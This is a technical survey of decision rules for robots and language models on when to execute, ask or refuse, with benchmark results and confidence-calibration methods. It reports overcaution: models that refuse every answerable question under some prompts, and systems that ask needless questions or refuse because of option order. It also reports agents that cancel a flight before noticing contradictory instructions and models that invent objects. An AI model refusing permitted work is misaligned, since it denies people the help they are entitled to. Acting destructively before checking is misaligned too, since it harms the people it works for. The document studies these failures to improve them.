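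Another reason to take care with the second decision is that an uninformative reply can lead the robot to act. After the person replies, CATWAY can only execute or refuse, and with these costs it should execute if P(clear) is above 5/6. Suppose a robot thinks an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear and a 10% chance of being unsafe. Because P(clear) is below 0.95, it asks the person to clarify. The person says, "Yes, go ahead", which reveals nothing about the danger. If the robot's estimate stays at 90%, it now carries out the instruction.

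By the value-of-information test, the robot should not have asked that question, because the reply could not change its estimate of the danger. It should have asked for a relevant fact, such as whether anyone was standing near the arm, or checked with a sensor. Asking for confirmation is useful mainly when an instruction is ambiguous, because the speaker knows best what it means.

### How the rule performed

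Derner tested CATWAY on written instructions and scene descriptions. No robot carried out the plans, even in simulation. The household set contained 873 instructions. Public datasets supplied 171 matched pairs of clear and ambiguous kitchen tasks, 135 matched pairs of safe and unsafe ones, and some further clear and unsafe instructions. Derner added 150 infeasible requests, each for a variety of object missing from the scene. He used 432 of the instructions to fit the system and 441 to test it.

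He then tested the system without refitting it in two new settings, an industrial assembly cell and an indoor delivery robot. Each had ten safety rules and 25 tasks, and each task came in a clear, an ambiguous, an infeasible and an unsafe version. He excluded the instructions he had seen during development, which left 181. As a final check, he used 198 instructions from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation test by other researchers. TRUST-NAV has no unsafe instructions.

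The test covered three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. For each instruction, CATWAY prompts the model ten times to choose which of the four conditions applies, and once to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A statistical model fitted on the labelled household instructions turns these answers into a probability for each condition, and the loss matrix then determines the response.

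Three of the comparison systems used the same models directly. With the direct prompt, the model had to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse". The cost-aware prompt also included the loss matrix. The unguarded agent wrote a plan for the robot, and the plan's first step counted as the agent's decision. A fourth system, the conformal set rule, was fitted on the same household instructions as CATWAY. It keeps every condition that it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and asks unless all of them require the same response.

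The mean loss per instruction, averaged over the six configurations, was:

| System | Model calls per decision | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.28 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Conformal set rule | 10 | 0.40 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 1 | 0.57 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 1 | 0.82 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Direct prompt | 1 | 0.83 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

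A loss of 0.28 is equivalent to just over one needless question for every four instructions. On the household test, CATWAY did significantly better than each of the three systems that used the models directly, in all six configurations.

CATWAY also executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the household set and the new settings, in any of the six configurations. Over those 852 decisions it refused 849 times and asked three times, and it still refused after a scripted person told it to go ahead. The other systems rarely executed unsafe instructions either. The cost-aware prompt did so in five of its 852 decisions, the unguarded agent in three and the direct prompt in one. These numbers are too small to show that CATWAY is safer. For any one configuration, zero out of 142 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

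CATWAY's advantage on the household test therefore came mostly from handling ambiguous and infeasible instructions better. It did worse on clear instructions, executing only 72% of them, compared with 92% for the direct prompt. It also asked questions about 29% of the household instructions, compared with 23% for the direct prompt.

Failing to execute clear instructions would matter more in an ordinary home. Nearly 60% of the household test instructions were ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, which is probably far more than a real robot would receive. By a rough calculation from the averages, the direct prompt would have the lower loss if fewer than about one in six instructions were problematic. This assumes that every clear instruction a system failed to execute led to a question. An operator should therefore fit the system on a realistic mix of instructions, which would also make it less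 likely to treat clear ones as problematic.

CATWAY's results are weaker outside the household set. It did significantly better than the direct systems in 9 of 18 comparisons in the new settings and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It significantly outperformed the cost-aware prompt in only two of six configurations on each. A prompt that states the costs needs one model call instead of CATWAY's eleven, so it may be the better choice for a model that reliably follows stated costs.

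The conformal set rule did about as well as CATWAY in the new settings and slightly better on TRUST-NAV, although neither difference was significant. Comparing these two systems is fairer than comparing CATWAY with the prompts or the unguarded agent, because both learned from the same labelled instructions and the others had none. Even on the household test, CATWAY's advantage over the conformal rule was significant in only two configurations. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only the fitting data, but he had defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results, which may have favoured CATWAY.

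The evidence for deriving decisions from stated costs is stronger than the evidence for CATWAY's way of doing so. An advantage of CATWAY is that an operator can change the loss matrix without refitting the probabilities. When Derner varied the cost of an unsafe action from 5 to 100, CATWAY's mean loss in the new settings stayed between 0.05 and 0.09.

### When every vote agrees

Derner also tried a simpler version that used only the ten votes. In two of the six configurations, this version never executed a clear instruction on any test set, even when all ten votes were "clear".

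The reason lies in how the system turns votes into probabilities. Ten votes out of ten don't prove that an instruction is clear, so the system adds a small number, v, to the count for each of the four conditions. After a unanimous vote for "clear", the probabilities are

P(clear) = (10 + v)/(10 + 4v)

P(each other condition) = v/(10 + 4v)

The three weights in the rule for executing add up to 5 + 2 + 18 = 25, so the system executes only if 10 + v is greater than 25v. This means v must be below 10/24, or about 0.417.

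For Gemma without reasoning, the household data gave a v of 0.447. A unanimous vote then meant an 88.6% chance that the instruction was clear, so the system asked. With a v of 0.398, the chance would have been 89.7%, and the system would have executed the instruction. Because Gemma's votes were unanimous for 98% of the instructions used for fitting, this difference of about one percentage point determined whether the system asked or executed in almost every case.

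Asking was defensible on the household test, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous votes for "clear" were wrong. In the new settings, all 42 unanimous votes for "clear" were right, so the system asked 42 needless questions. Its mean loss there was 0.271, compared with 0.094 for the direct prompt, which didn't use the loss matrix.

The problem gets worse as the cost of danger rises. If executing an unsafe instruction costs 100, a system would ask about every instruction that received ten votes for "clear" unless v was below 0.096. The fitted value was above that in five of the six configurations.

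The full version of CATWAY avoids this because two instructions that both receive ten votes for "clear" can still have different scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. In the new settings, it executed between 89% and 100% of such instructions, depending on the configuration. For operators who use votes alone, Derner suggests monitoring how often the robot asks about an instruction and the person then confirms it unchanged. A rising share would suggest that the robot has become too cautious, although he hasn't tested this as a warning sign.

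## Whether current models decline when they should

CATWAY puts a statistical model and a loss matrix between the language model and the robot. Letting the language model determine when to decline would be simpler, but it would work only if the model could detect when it lacks the evidence to answer and become more cautious as errors become more serious. Researchers have tested both abilities since late 2025. Many of the tested models already have successors, so the date of each result matters.

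### Questions about a home

In December 2025 Wu and colleagues, who devised the wet-floor example, asked 50 non-experts to watch first-person videos of indoor scenes and write questions for a robot there. Two annotators tried to answer each of the 500 questions from the video, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Of these questions, 162 (32.4%) lacked the context needed for an answer. Older participants often used vaguer wording, which matters for robots meant to help elderly people. The share could differ in real use, since people know their own homes better than a stranger's.

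The team sorted such questions into five kinds and built a test called AbstainEQA, which combines 1,636 unanswerable questions with 1,636 answerable ones. In the main version, a model sees images from a recorded tour of the scene and must either answer or decline. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the six models, declined:

| Why the robot can't answer | Example | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
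|---|---|---|---|
| The images lack the information | "Who put the vase on the table?" | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| It would have to touch or open something | "What is inside the box?" | 60.9% | 98.7% |
| The question assumes something false | "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" (there is none) | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| The answer is a matter of taste | "Is the painting on the wall beautiful?" | 15.1% | 75.2% |
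| The question fits several objects | "What is on the white cabinet?" (there are several) | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| All kinds | | 42.79% | 91.17% |

GPT-5 declined 22.19% of the unanswerable questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 1.04%. These rates may be slightly too low, because Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to recognise refusals, and it caught 85% of them in a check against human labels.

The overall rate weights all five kinds of question equally, but they carry different risks. Calling a painting beautiful harms nobody, and describing the wrong cabinet usually wastes a few seconds. The wet-floor question belongs in the first row, where the models did best. Even there, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about one question in seven without the necessary information, and GPT-5 answered nearly half.

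### Prompting and fine-tuning

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that it may need to decline. Wu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, and got the following results:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions it declined (recall) | 28.6% | 75.9% |
| Share of its refusals that were justified (precision) | 76.9% | 56.8% |
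| Answerable questions it declined | 9% | 58% |

The last row can be calculated from the other two because the test has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The instruction made the model decline much more often but did not improve its choices between answering and declining, which were correct 60% of the time without the instruction and 59% with it.

Whether the instruction is worth using depends on the costs. Suppose that 32.4% of questions are unanswerable, as in the survey. For every 100 questions, the instruction then prevents about 15 unfounded answers and adds about 33 needless refusals. It pays for itself if an unfounded answer is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a needless refusal. But if an unfounded answer is more than about 3.7 times as bad, the robot would do better still to decline every question. The instruction is therefore the best choice only in a narrow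 range of costs, and a false "dry" about a bathroom floor lies far outside it. (This calculation leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, which would strengthen the case for declining.)

In one version of the test, a simulated robot explored the home before answering. There, a longer prompt that described all five kinds of unanswerable question led the system to decline 183 of the 184 unanswerable questions, but also all 184 answerable ones.

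Fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) seemed to work much better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then chose correctly between answering and declining 86.5% of the time. However, it still scored 85.9% when given random images, and a version trained without images also scored 86.5%. A simple classifier based only on which words a question contained reached 85.9%. The fine-tuned models had learned to associate certain words, such as "who", with unanswerable questions.

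Part of the problem is the test, whose unanswerable questions are worded differently from its answerable ones. A robot that relied on wording to decide when to decline would be dangerous, because a question like "Is the bathroom floor wet?" is worded the same whether the robot looked a minute ago or has never entered the room.

### Newer models

Yeke and colleagues tested later models in May 2026, this time on instructions for a robot arm. Their test, RoboAbstention, has 6,069 instructions based on images from robotics datasets, and a model should not carry out any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions, ahead of GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a Google model designed for robots, abstained on 16.5%. The six models abstained on an average of 41.3% of requests that named an absent object, but only 2.6% of requests that could refer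 to several objects.

An automated analysis of GPT 5.4's failures found 964 cases in which the model picked one of several possible targets without asking. In 702 cases it treated a doubtful object as confirmed, and in 430 it invented an object. In another 188 it planned to squeeze or lift something to learn about it, although the robot had no sense of touch.

Some of these failures might be acceptable in a real home. In 287 cases GPT 5.4 planned to search for the object before acting, which is reasonable if the robot stops when the search fails. Choosing one of several similar blocks is also fine if the owner would accept any of them.

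Prompting also had a large effect on this test. On a sample of 1,000 instructions, adding an explicit policy on declining and a few examples to the prompt raised the refusal rate from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT 5.4 Mini. The test doesn't show how many good instructions the prompted models would also have refused, because a robot that refused everything would score 100%.

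*UtilityBench* measures both kinds of mistake, though only on written questions. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave 20 models 15,000 questions, half of which called for a refusal or a request for clarification. The results, from October 2026, include the following:

| Model | Declined when it should | Answered correctly when it could |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.9% | 61.7% |
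| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.9% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4% | 75.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5 and answered more questions correctly, but it was worse at declining. The prompt for every model in the table included a short hint about refusing. Lei and colleagues tested four models both with and without the hint. Without it, each model answered more than 70% of the questions, although it should have declined half of them. With the hint, the best rates are similar to those that prompting produced on RoboAbstention. These rates are weak evidence about robots, though, because a written question doesn't require a model to judge what a camera has and hasn't captured.

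Letting a model reason for longer often makes it decline less. In the test by Wu and colleagues, the largest Qwen3-VL model declined 31.3% of unanswerable questions without a reasoning step and 21.7% with one. Yeke and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT 5.4, and suggest that extra reasoning may help a model construct a plausible plan for an instruction it should reject. On *UtilityBench*, GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of justified refusals also fell, from 78.5% to 62.5%, at the highest reasoning setting, but its rate of correct answers rose from 61.3% to 76.6%. Its overall score, which weights errors by seriousness, improved slightly.

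### Refusals that depend on the order of the options

A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Pathak and Krishna tested for this in September 2026 with the simulated robot arm described earlier. They caused each failure themselves, for example by weakening the grip or dimming the light, so they knew the true cause. They showed each of six open vision-language models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, eight camera frames from each failed attempt and had it choose the cause from a list that included "cannot be determined".

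A further test of three of the models changed only the wording and position of the refusal option. When the option came last, Qwen2.5-VL chose it for every dropped object and for 78% of the cases where the arm failed to find an object. When it came first, those rates fell to between 3% and 6% for dropped objects and to 0% for failures to find an object. Moving the option from last to first, with the wording unchanged, cut the refusal rate of Cosmos-Reason2, a model Nvidia built for physical reasoning, from 94% to 3% on failures to find an object. With the refusal option first, Qwen2.5-VL chose the second option in the list for 33 of 35 dropped objects.

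Cosmos-Reason2 and its relative Cosmos3-Nano almost always refused to diagnose why an object was dropped, regardless of where the option to refuse appeared. This was sensible, because the images showed little about grip strength or weight. But Cosmos3-Nano also refused most of the time when the arm had failed to find an object, although images are usually enough to identify the cause of those failures. Its refusals, though consistent, were therefore not based on the evidence.

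The models' stated confidence was no more useful. Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object. Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". If confidence never varies, a threshold on it will either allow every action or block every action.

Removing the refusal option did not produce accurate diagnoses either. Without it, the best model in Pathak and Krishna's study identified the cause of 34% of the dropped objects, while naming the most common cause every time would have scored 40%.

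These findings come from a simulator study with 35 or 36 test cases for each type of failure and no frontier models. Other models do give useful confidence figures. Lei and colleagues found that self-reported confidence helped to rank responses to written questions for all five models they tried, and Gemma 27B declined more often as its confidence fell. But the simulator experiment shows that a high refusal rate can result from the prompt's layout. An operator who sees a model refuse often should reorder the options before concluding that it is cautious.

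### Stating the cost of an error

A model that is equally unsure about two tasks should be more ready to decline the one where more is at stake. Software agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel, don't appear to do this unprompted. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in July 2026 on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and decline the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. The agents declined almost as often when the task only required a report (62%) as when it would change something, such as deleting a file (63%).

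Liu and colleagues also found that some agents acted first and recognised the problem afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A robot would make the same mistake if it poured the wrong liquid and then reported its uncertainty.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether 11 frontier models decline more often when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. They gave the models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much with the penalty.

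Suppose a model gets one point for each correct answer, loses points for each wrong one, and gets zero for declining. If it answers every question and is right 90% of the time, it averages 0.4 points per question when the penalty for a wrong answer is 5 points, −1.6 when it is 25, and −9.1 when it is 100. At the two higher penalties, it would score better by declining every question.

Pathak and Krishna found the same insensitivity when they set the cost of asking a person for help at 1, 3, 6 and 10. On dropped objects, the models' diagnoses were right about 32% of the time, so by the break-even formula they should have asked when a question cost less than about 5.3 and acted when it cost more. Three models asked almost every time at every cost, and Llama 3.2 asked in fewer than 30% of cases even when a question cost 1. When a question cost 10, Qwen2.5-VL kept asking and incurred an average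 cost of 14.1 per dropped object, compared with an expected 7.8 if it had always acted on its own diagnosis.

In another version, the prompt stated the rule itself, which was to ask whenever the chance of being right fell below the calculated threshold. Cosmos-Reason2 then asked about only 11% of the dropped objects. It always gave its confidence as 100, so under the rule it should act. A correct rule therefore doesn't help much if the model can't estimate its own accuracy.

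Lei and colleagues asked four models to consider the risk of each question before answering, without stating any costs. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher with this prompt than with the plain hint about refusing. The other three scored lower, and two of them barely improved on their scores with no extra prompt. The models had to estimate the harm themselves, which is harder than following a stated cost.

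Training can get models to decline when mistakes are serious, which prompts often fail to do. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a mistake. On difficult mathematics problems, a model trained with no penalty got 11.4% wrong and hardly ever declined, while one trained with a penalty of 10 got 2.75% wrong and declined to answer 34%. If a mistake loses 10 points, the model trained with the penalty averages about 0.35 points per problem and the other about −0.25. If a mistake loses only 1 point, the model trained with the penalty does worse, averaging 0.60 points to the other's 0.77.

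A model trained this way suits one penalty, but the consequences of declining can change within seconds as a car moves from the kerb into traffic. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its behaviour changed in the right direction, but only weakly, and it did not match the models trained for each penalty.

### Putting the decision outside the model

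Pathak and Krishna conclude that the decision to ask should depend on measured accuracy and set costs, not on the model's confidence. Before a robot goes into service, its operator would stage failures of each type and record how often the model diagnoses them correctly. The operator would also assign costs to a repair, a wrong repair, a question and a sensor reading. Ordinary software could then calculate which response has the lowest cost for each type of failure.

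Suppose the staged tests show that a model correctly diagnoses 32% of dropped objects and 80% of failures to find an object. With the values used earlier, the robot should ask if its accuracy is below 59%. The software would therefore ask a person about every dropped object and let the robot act when it fails to find something. If the person is busy and the penalty for asking doubles from 3 to 6, the threshold falls to 24%, and the robot should act in both cases. The software makes this change reliably because it only compares two numbers.

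This kind of gate treats all dropped objects alike, so it can't pick out the ones the model has diagnosed correctly. That would require a confidence estimate for each case. Staged failures may also be easier or harder than real ones, and the measured accuracy goes out of date when the model or the surroundings change. The gate is still better than a confidence figure that never varies.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a particular question can be answered, but simple checks outside the model can sometimes determine this. For the wet-floor question, the software could search the robot's log for a recent image of the bathroom and block the answer if it finds none, even if the model's confidence is high.

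The best evidence for leaving more of the decision to the model comes from Derner's tests in November 2026. The prompt that stated the loss matrix performed best among the simple alternatives to CATWAY. Compared with the direct prompt, it reduced the average loss on the household instructions in all six configurations, by 0.11 to 0.58 per instruction. The reduction averaged 0.36 for models with a reasoning step and 0.15 for those without. In the new settings, when the models reasoned first, the prompt's average loss was within about 0.06 of CATWAY's for all three models and slightly lower than CATWAY's for one of them.

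Earlier work that Derner cites supports the same conclusion. In one study, stating a cost ratio brought models' decisions about when to escalate a case closer to the best rule, mainly in models that reason. In another, stating penalties improved models' decisions about when to abstain, but they remained far from optimal. Reasoning may therefore help a model apply costs stated in the prompt, even though it often makes models less willing to decline when the prompt states none.

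Two features of Derner's test limit what it shows about robots. First, the models read scene descriptions instead of interpreting images, which can make a large difference. When Pathak and Krishna replaced the images with one sentence stating the relevant fact, two of their models chose the right cause at least 90% of the time. Second, Derner did not rerun the cost-aware prompt with different costs. Part of the loss matrix's benefit may have come from reminding the models that asking and refusing were acceptable, as a plain hint does, rather than from the models weighing the figures.

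An operator can check this before relying on such a prompt by testing the robot on the same cases several times, using its own camera images and changing the stated cost of a question each time. If the robot asks just as often when the stated cost is 10 as when it is 1, the prompt is not controlling the trade-off, and software outside the model should decide whether to ask.

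## Building a confidence estimate that a threshold can use

A robot needs a confidence estimate for each case if it is to treat cases differently, which Pathak and Krishna's gate can't do. It can take the estimate from the model's own output or get it by comparing several answers, movements or models.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Many models produce a confidence figure as a by-product. A language model builds its answer from tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to each one. Some vision-language-action models choose movements this way. OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, splits each movement into seven components, such as vertical motion and gripper opening, and picks one of 256 values for each. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen values to estimate confidence.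 This takes almost no extra computation, but it works only for models that use tokens. The probability also applies to the choice of token, not to the success of the task. A model that could equally well call an object a mug or a cup gives each word about 50%, even if it has no doubt about the object.

Comparing repeated answers, as CATWAY does with its ten votes, avoids this problem if the software counts "mug" and "cup" as the same answer. The method multiplies the number of model calls, and it fails when a model repeats the same mistake, as Gemma did in some of its unanimous votes. A robot also can't pour the same glass of milk ten times to find out how often it spills. Zollo and Zemel instead reworded each instruction 20 times and averaged the model's confidence over the versions, while the robot followed only the original. For OpenVLA, this reduced the average gap between confidence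 and success rate by up to about 40%.

A developer can also ask a model to state its confidence, which requires only that the model can answer in text. The numbers it gives may be uninformative, as they were for the models that always gave 50 or 100. Current vision-language-action models often can't answer such questions.

Many newer robot models produce continuous movements instead of tokens, so they have no token probabilities. They start from random noise and refine it into a movement, and different noise gives a different movement. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) describes a system that generates several movements for the same camera image and measures their spread as the standard deviation across the movements, averaged over the directions of travel and the steps the robot is about to carry out.

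Suppose a cup stands in the way, and half of the movements pass 5 cm to its left and half 5 cm to its right. Both paths are safe, but their average goes straight into the cup. The system avoids this collision because it executes the average only when the spread is below a threshold, and here the spread is large.

A small spread can be more dangerous, because one model's movements may all share the same mistake. Comparing separately trained models can help. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) explain in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that such models tend to give similar outputs where their training data are dense and can differ where the data are sparse. But this requires training and running each extra model. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the extra training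 by copying one model and making small random changes to each copy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

### Turning scores into probabilities

Chow's rule computes a threshold from costs, but the threshold works only if the confidence figures behave like probabilities. To check this, an operator can run the robot on questions with known answers, group its answers by confidence, and count how many were right in each group. The table shows invented results for 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The last column shows the same confidence figures after a correction.

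| Confidence | Answers | Share right | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 56% | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 66% | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 80% | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 92% | 0.91 |

This robot is overconfident. Suppose an error costs 10 and declining costs 1, so the threshold is 0.9. The robot then acts on its answers with 0.95 confidence, although one in five of them is wrong. Researchers often summarise such a table by its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers, weighted by group size. Here it is about 0.105 before the correction and 0.01 after.

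The correction is temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) introduced for neural networks. Before such a model outputs probabilities, it gives each possible answer i a raw score z_i. As *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) explains, the method divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature. The usual formula then turns the results into probabilities:

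p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A T of 1 changes nothing, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. For a question with two possible answers, a T of 2 replaces the odds with their square root, so odds of 99 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and the probability falls from 0.99 to about 0.91. The operator chooses the T that makes the results on a separate set of labelled cases most probable, which for this table is about 2. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the model's accuracy stays the same. Dividing the scores by T doesn't change which answer has the highest score.

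With the corrected figures and a threshold of 0.9, the robot acts only on the 400 answers at 0.91. If an error were 20 times as bad as declining, the threshold would be 0.95 and the robot would decline every question. Temperature scaling can't make a model's answers more reliable, but it can reveal that the model isn't good enough for a task.

### When ranking is enough

An operator can also skip the correction and choose a cut-off by trying several on labelled cases. Gaus and colleagues give a formula for the average cost at each cut-off τ:

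J(τ) = C_err × Risk(τ) × Cov(τ) + C_def × (1 − Cov(τ))

Cov is the coverage, Risk is the executed error rate, and C_err and C_def are the costs of an error and of declining. The operator picks the cut-off with the lowest J. For the uncorrected figures above, with costs of 10 and 1, the results are:

| Act if confidence is at least | Coverage | Executed error rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
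| 0.60 | 100% | 20.4% | 2.04 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 17.8% | 1.70 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 13.1% | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 40% | 8.0% | 0.92 |

Declining every question would cost 1.00, so the best threshold is 0.99. It selects the same 400 answers as a threshold of 0.9 did with the corrected figures. The overconfidence does no harm here because only the order of the answers matters. The operator could choose a threshold for the spread of movements in the same way, although it is a distance, not a probability.

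A calibrated confidence estimate is useful for setting a threshold only if it also tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always gives its average success rate as its confidence. Because that figure never varies, no threshold can use it to separate right answers from wrong ones.

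Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real systems with a perfect ranking, which would accept every right answer before any wrong one. The robot in the table was right 79.6% of the time, so with a perfect ranking it could act on that share of the questions without error. They show that temperature scaling does little to close the gap between real systems and a perfect ranking, because it rarely changes the order of the cases. Scores that use more of the model's internal information, or combine several models, can change the order, so they have more potential to narrow the gap.

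A cut-off tuned on data suits only one pair of costs. If a car moves from the kerb into a live lane, the costs change and the operator needs another cut-off ready. In the wet-floor question, a false "dry" was 100 times as bad as a false "wet", and comparing expected costs requires actual probabilities.

A dangerous fallback also lowers the best cut-off. If the fallback leads to an error costing 10 in 15% of declined cases, C_def rises from 1 to 2.5 and the best cut-off in the table falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The comparison between confidence scores depends less on the fallback. In Gaus and colleagues' simulation, that comparison barely changed when the robot drove straight on instead of waiting.

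### A good score can't rescue a poor model

Gaus and colleagues compared seven scores in May 2026, using three datasets in which a model recognises everyday activities:

| Dataset | Activities | Test examples | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy at which the scores became useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% | about 70% |
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | 46% | about 33% |

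Four of the scores use the probabilities from a single run, such as the highest probability or the gap between the top two. Two more come from running the model 30 times with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The last combines the outputs of three models.

To get weaker models, the team trained the same design on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times for each amount. They called a score useful if it ranked errors better than chance, with similar results in all three runs. Below the accuracies in the last column, the ranking was weak and varied between runs. A designer whose model is below that accuracy should improve it before adding a confidence threshold. The required accuracy depends on the dataset, so designers have to find it with a similar experiment on their own task.

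Above that level, the choice of score hardly mattered. At equal coverage on EGO4D, the other six scores led to the same decision as the standard score in at least 97.8% of cases. Replacing one simple score with another changed the accuracy of executed answers by less than half a percentage point. By contrast, acting on only the 10% most confident predictions cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%.

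That agreement doesn't mean the scores were good. The model was right on 63.5% of the examples, so with a perfect ranking that 10% would have contained no errors.

The threshold also mattered more than the score in the simulated passage. As the robot acted more often, its collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and its average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When the robot acted on about 40% of cases, four different scores led to very similar collision rates. The simulation assigned the seven activities arbitrarily to "left", "straight" and "right", so the rates don't predict how often a real robot would collide.

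### Confidence in a whole sequence of movements

A classifier makes one decision, but a vision-language-action model chooses many small movements, and the operator may learn only at the end whether the task succeeded. The model's confidence in a single movement can be irrelevant to whether the task succeeds. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a robot that moves without holding anything. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random, the model will have low confidence about whether to open or close it, although either choice is fine.

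They therefore train a separate predictor on complete attempts labelled as successes or failures. At each moment, it estimates the probability that the whole task will succeed. Their training method, borrowed from reinforcement learning, adjusts each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the final result. In tests with four robot models in simulation and one on a real arm, this gave better estimates than training every estimate directly on the final result. When the predictor also helped choose between possible movements, OpenVLA's success rate in simulation rose by 15%. The method needs failed attempts to learn from, which can be expensive or unsafe to collect on a real robot.

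How well confidence predicts success also depends on when it is measured. Zollo and Zemel followed OpenVLA through 500 attempts at each of three sets of tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulation of household jobs. The match between confidence and success improved until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or worsened. After a failure that can't be undone, such as knocking over a bottle, the model may still assign high confidence to its next movement even though the task is lost.

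Zollo and Zemel suggest that the threshold should change as the task progresses. In one illustration, a robot halts if it is close to an object and its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that stage. In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the robot knocked the bottle over, and the rule would have stopped it before the gripper touched the bottle. The rule would also have interrupted at least one attempt that succeeded.

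Averaging uncertainty over a whole attempt can hide the moment when the attempt goes wrong. Suppose a failed attempt has 200 steps, with an uncertainty of 0.1 on 190 of them and 0.9 on the 10 consecutive steps when the grip slips. Its average is 0.14, slightly lower than that of a successful attempt with a steady uncertainty of 0.15. If the software instead takes the highest average over any 50 consecutive steps, the failed attempt scores 0.26 and the successful one still scores 0.15.

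Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, tested this idea on OpenVLA in LIBERO. They tuned each method on half of the attempts and tested it on the other half. The measure was AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. A coin toss would score 0.5. The results for the longest tasks were:

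| Uncertainty score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average over the whole attempt | 0.468 |
| Highest average over 70 consecutive steps | 0.699 |
| Highest average over 60 steps, with more weight on back-and-forth movements | 0.738 |
| The same approach, with tuned weights for each component of movement | 0.838 |

Taking the highest value did worse than the plain average, because successful attempts also contain brief, harmless peaks. The window has to be long enough to smooth these out, and about 2.5 to 4.5 seconds worked best. When Tang and colleagues tuned the full method on a different set of tasks, it scored 0.715 on the long ones, so part of the improvement depends on tuning for the specific task. Even the best version classified only 74% of the long attempts correctly. Each score also covers a complete attempt, including anything after the failure, so these results don't show whether a warning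 would have come in time.

In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) present a robot model of the same name that predicts how far off each of its movements may be. It learned this from more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts. On seven tasks with real robots, an alarm went off when the predicted error rose sharply for three steps in a row. The team set the alarm so that it interrupted 10% of successful attempts, then recorded ten failures per task. On average, the alarm went off 1.54 seconds before the failure.

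That may be long enough for an arm to stop by itself, but a person called to help would hardly have time to react. Lou and colleagues say that the predicted error is not a probability of failure. An operator would therefore have to tune the alarm's threshold on data instead of computing it from costs.

### Unfamiliar situations

All these methods rely on new cases resembling the training or calibration data. A confident error is most likely when a robot meets something new, because the model may match it to the nearest thing it has learned. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites research in which both accuracy and calibration worsened as the inputs became less like the training data. A temperature fitted in one home may therefore be wrong in another. *The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar point about models that generate continuous movements,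 which must extrapolate in unfamiliar conditions.

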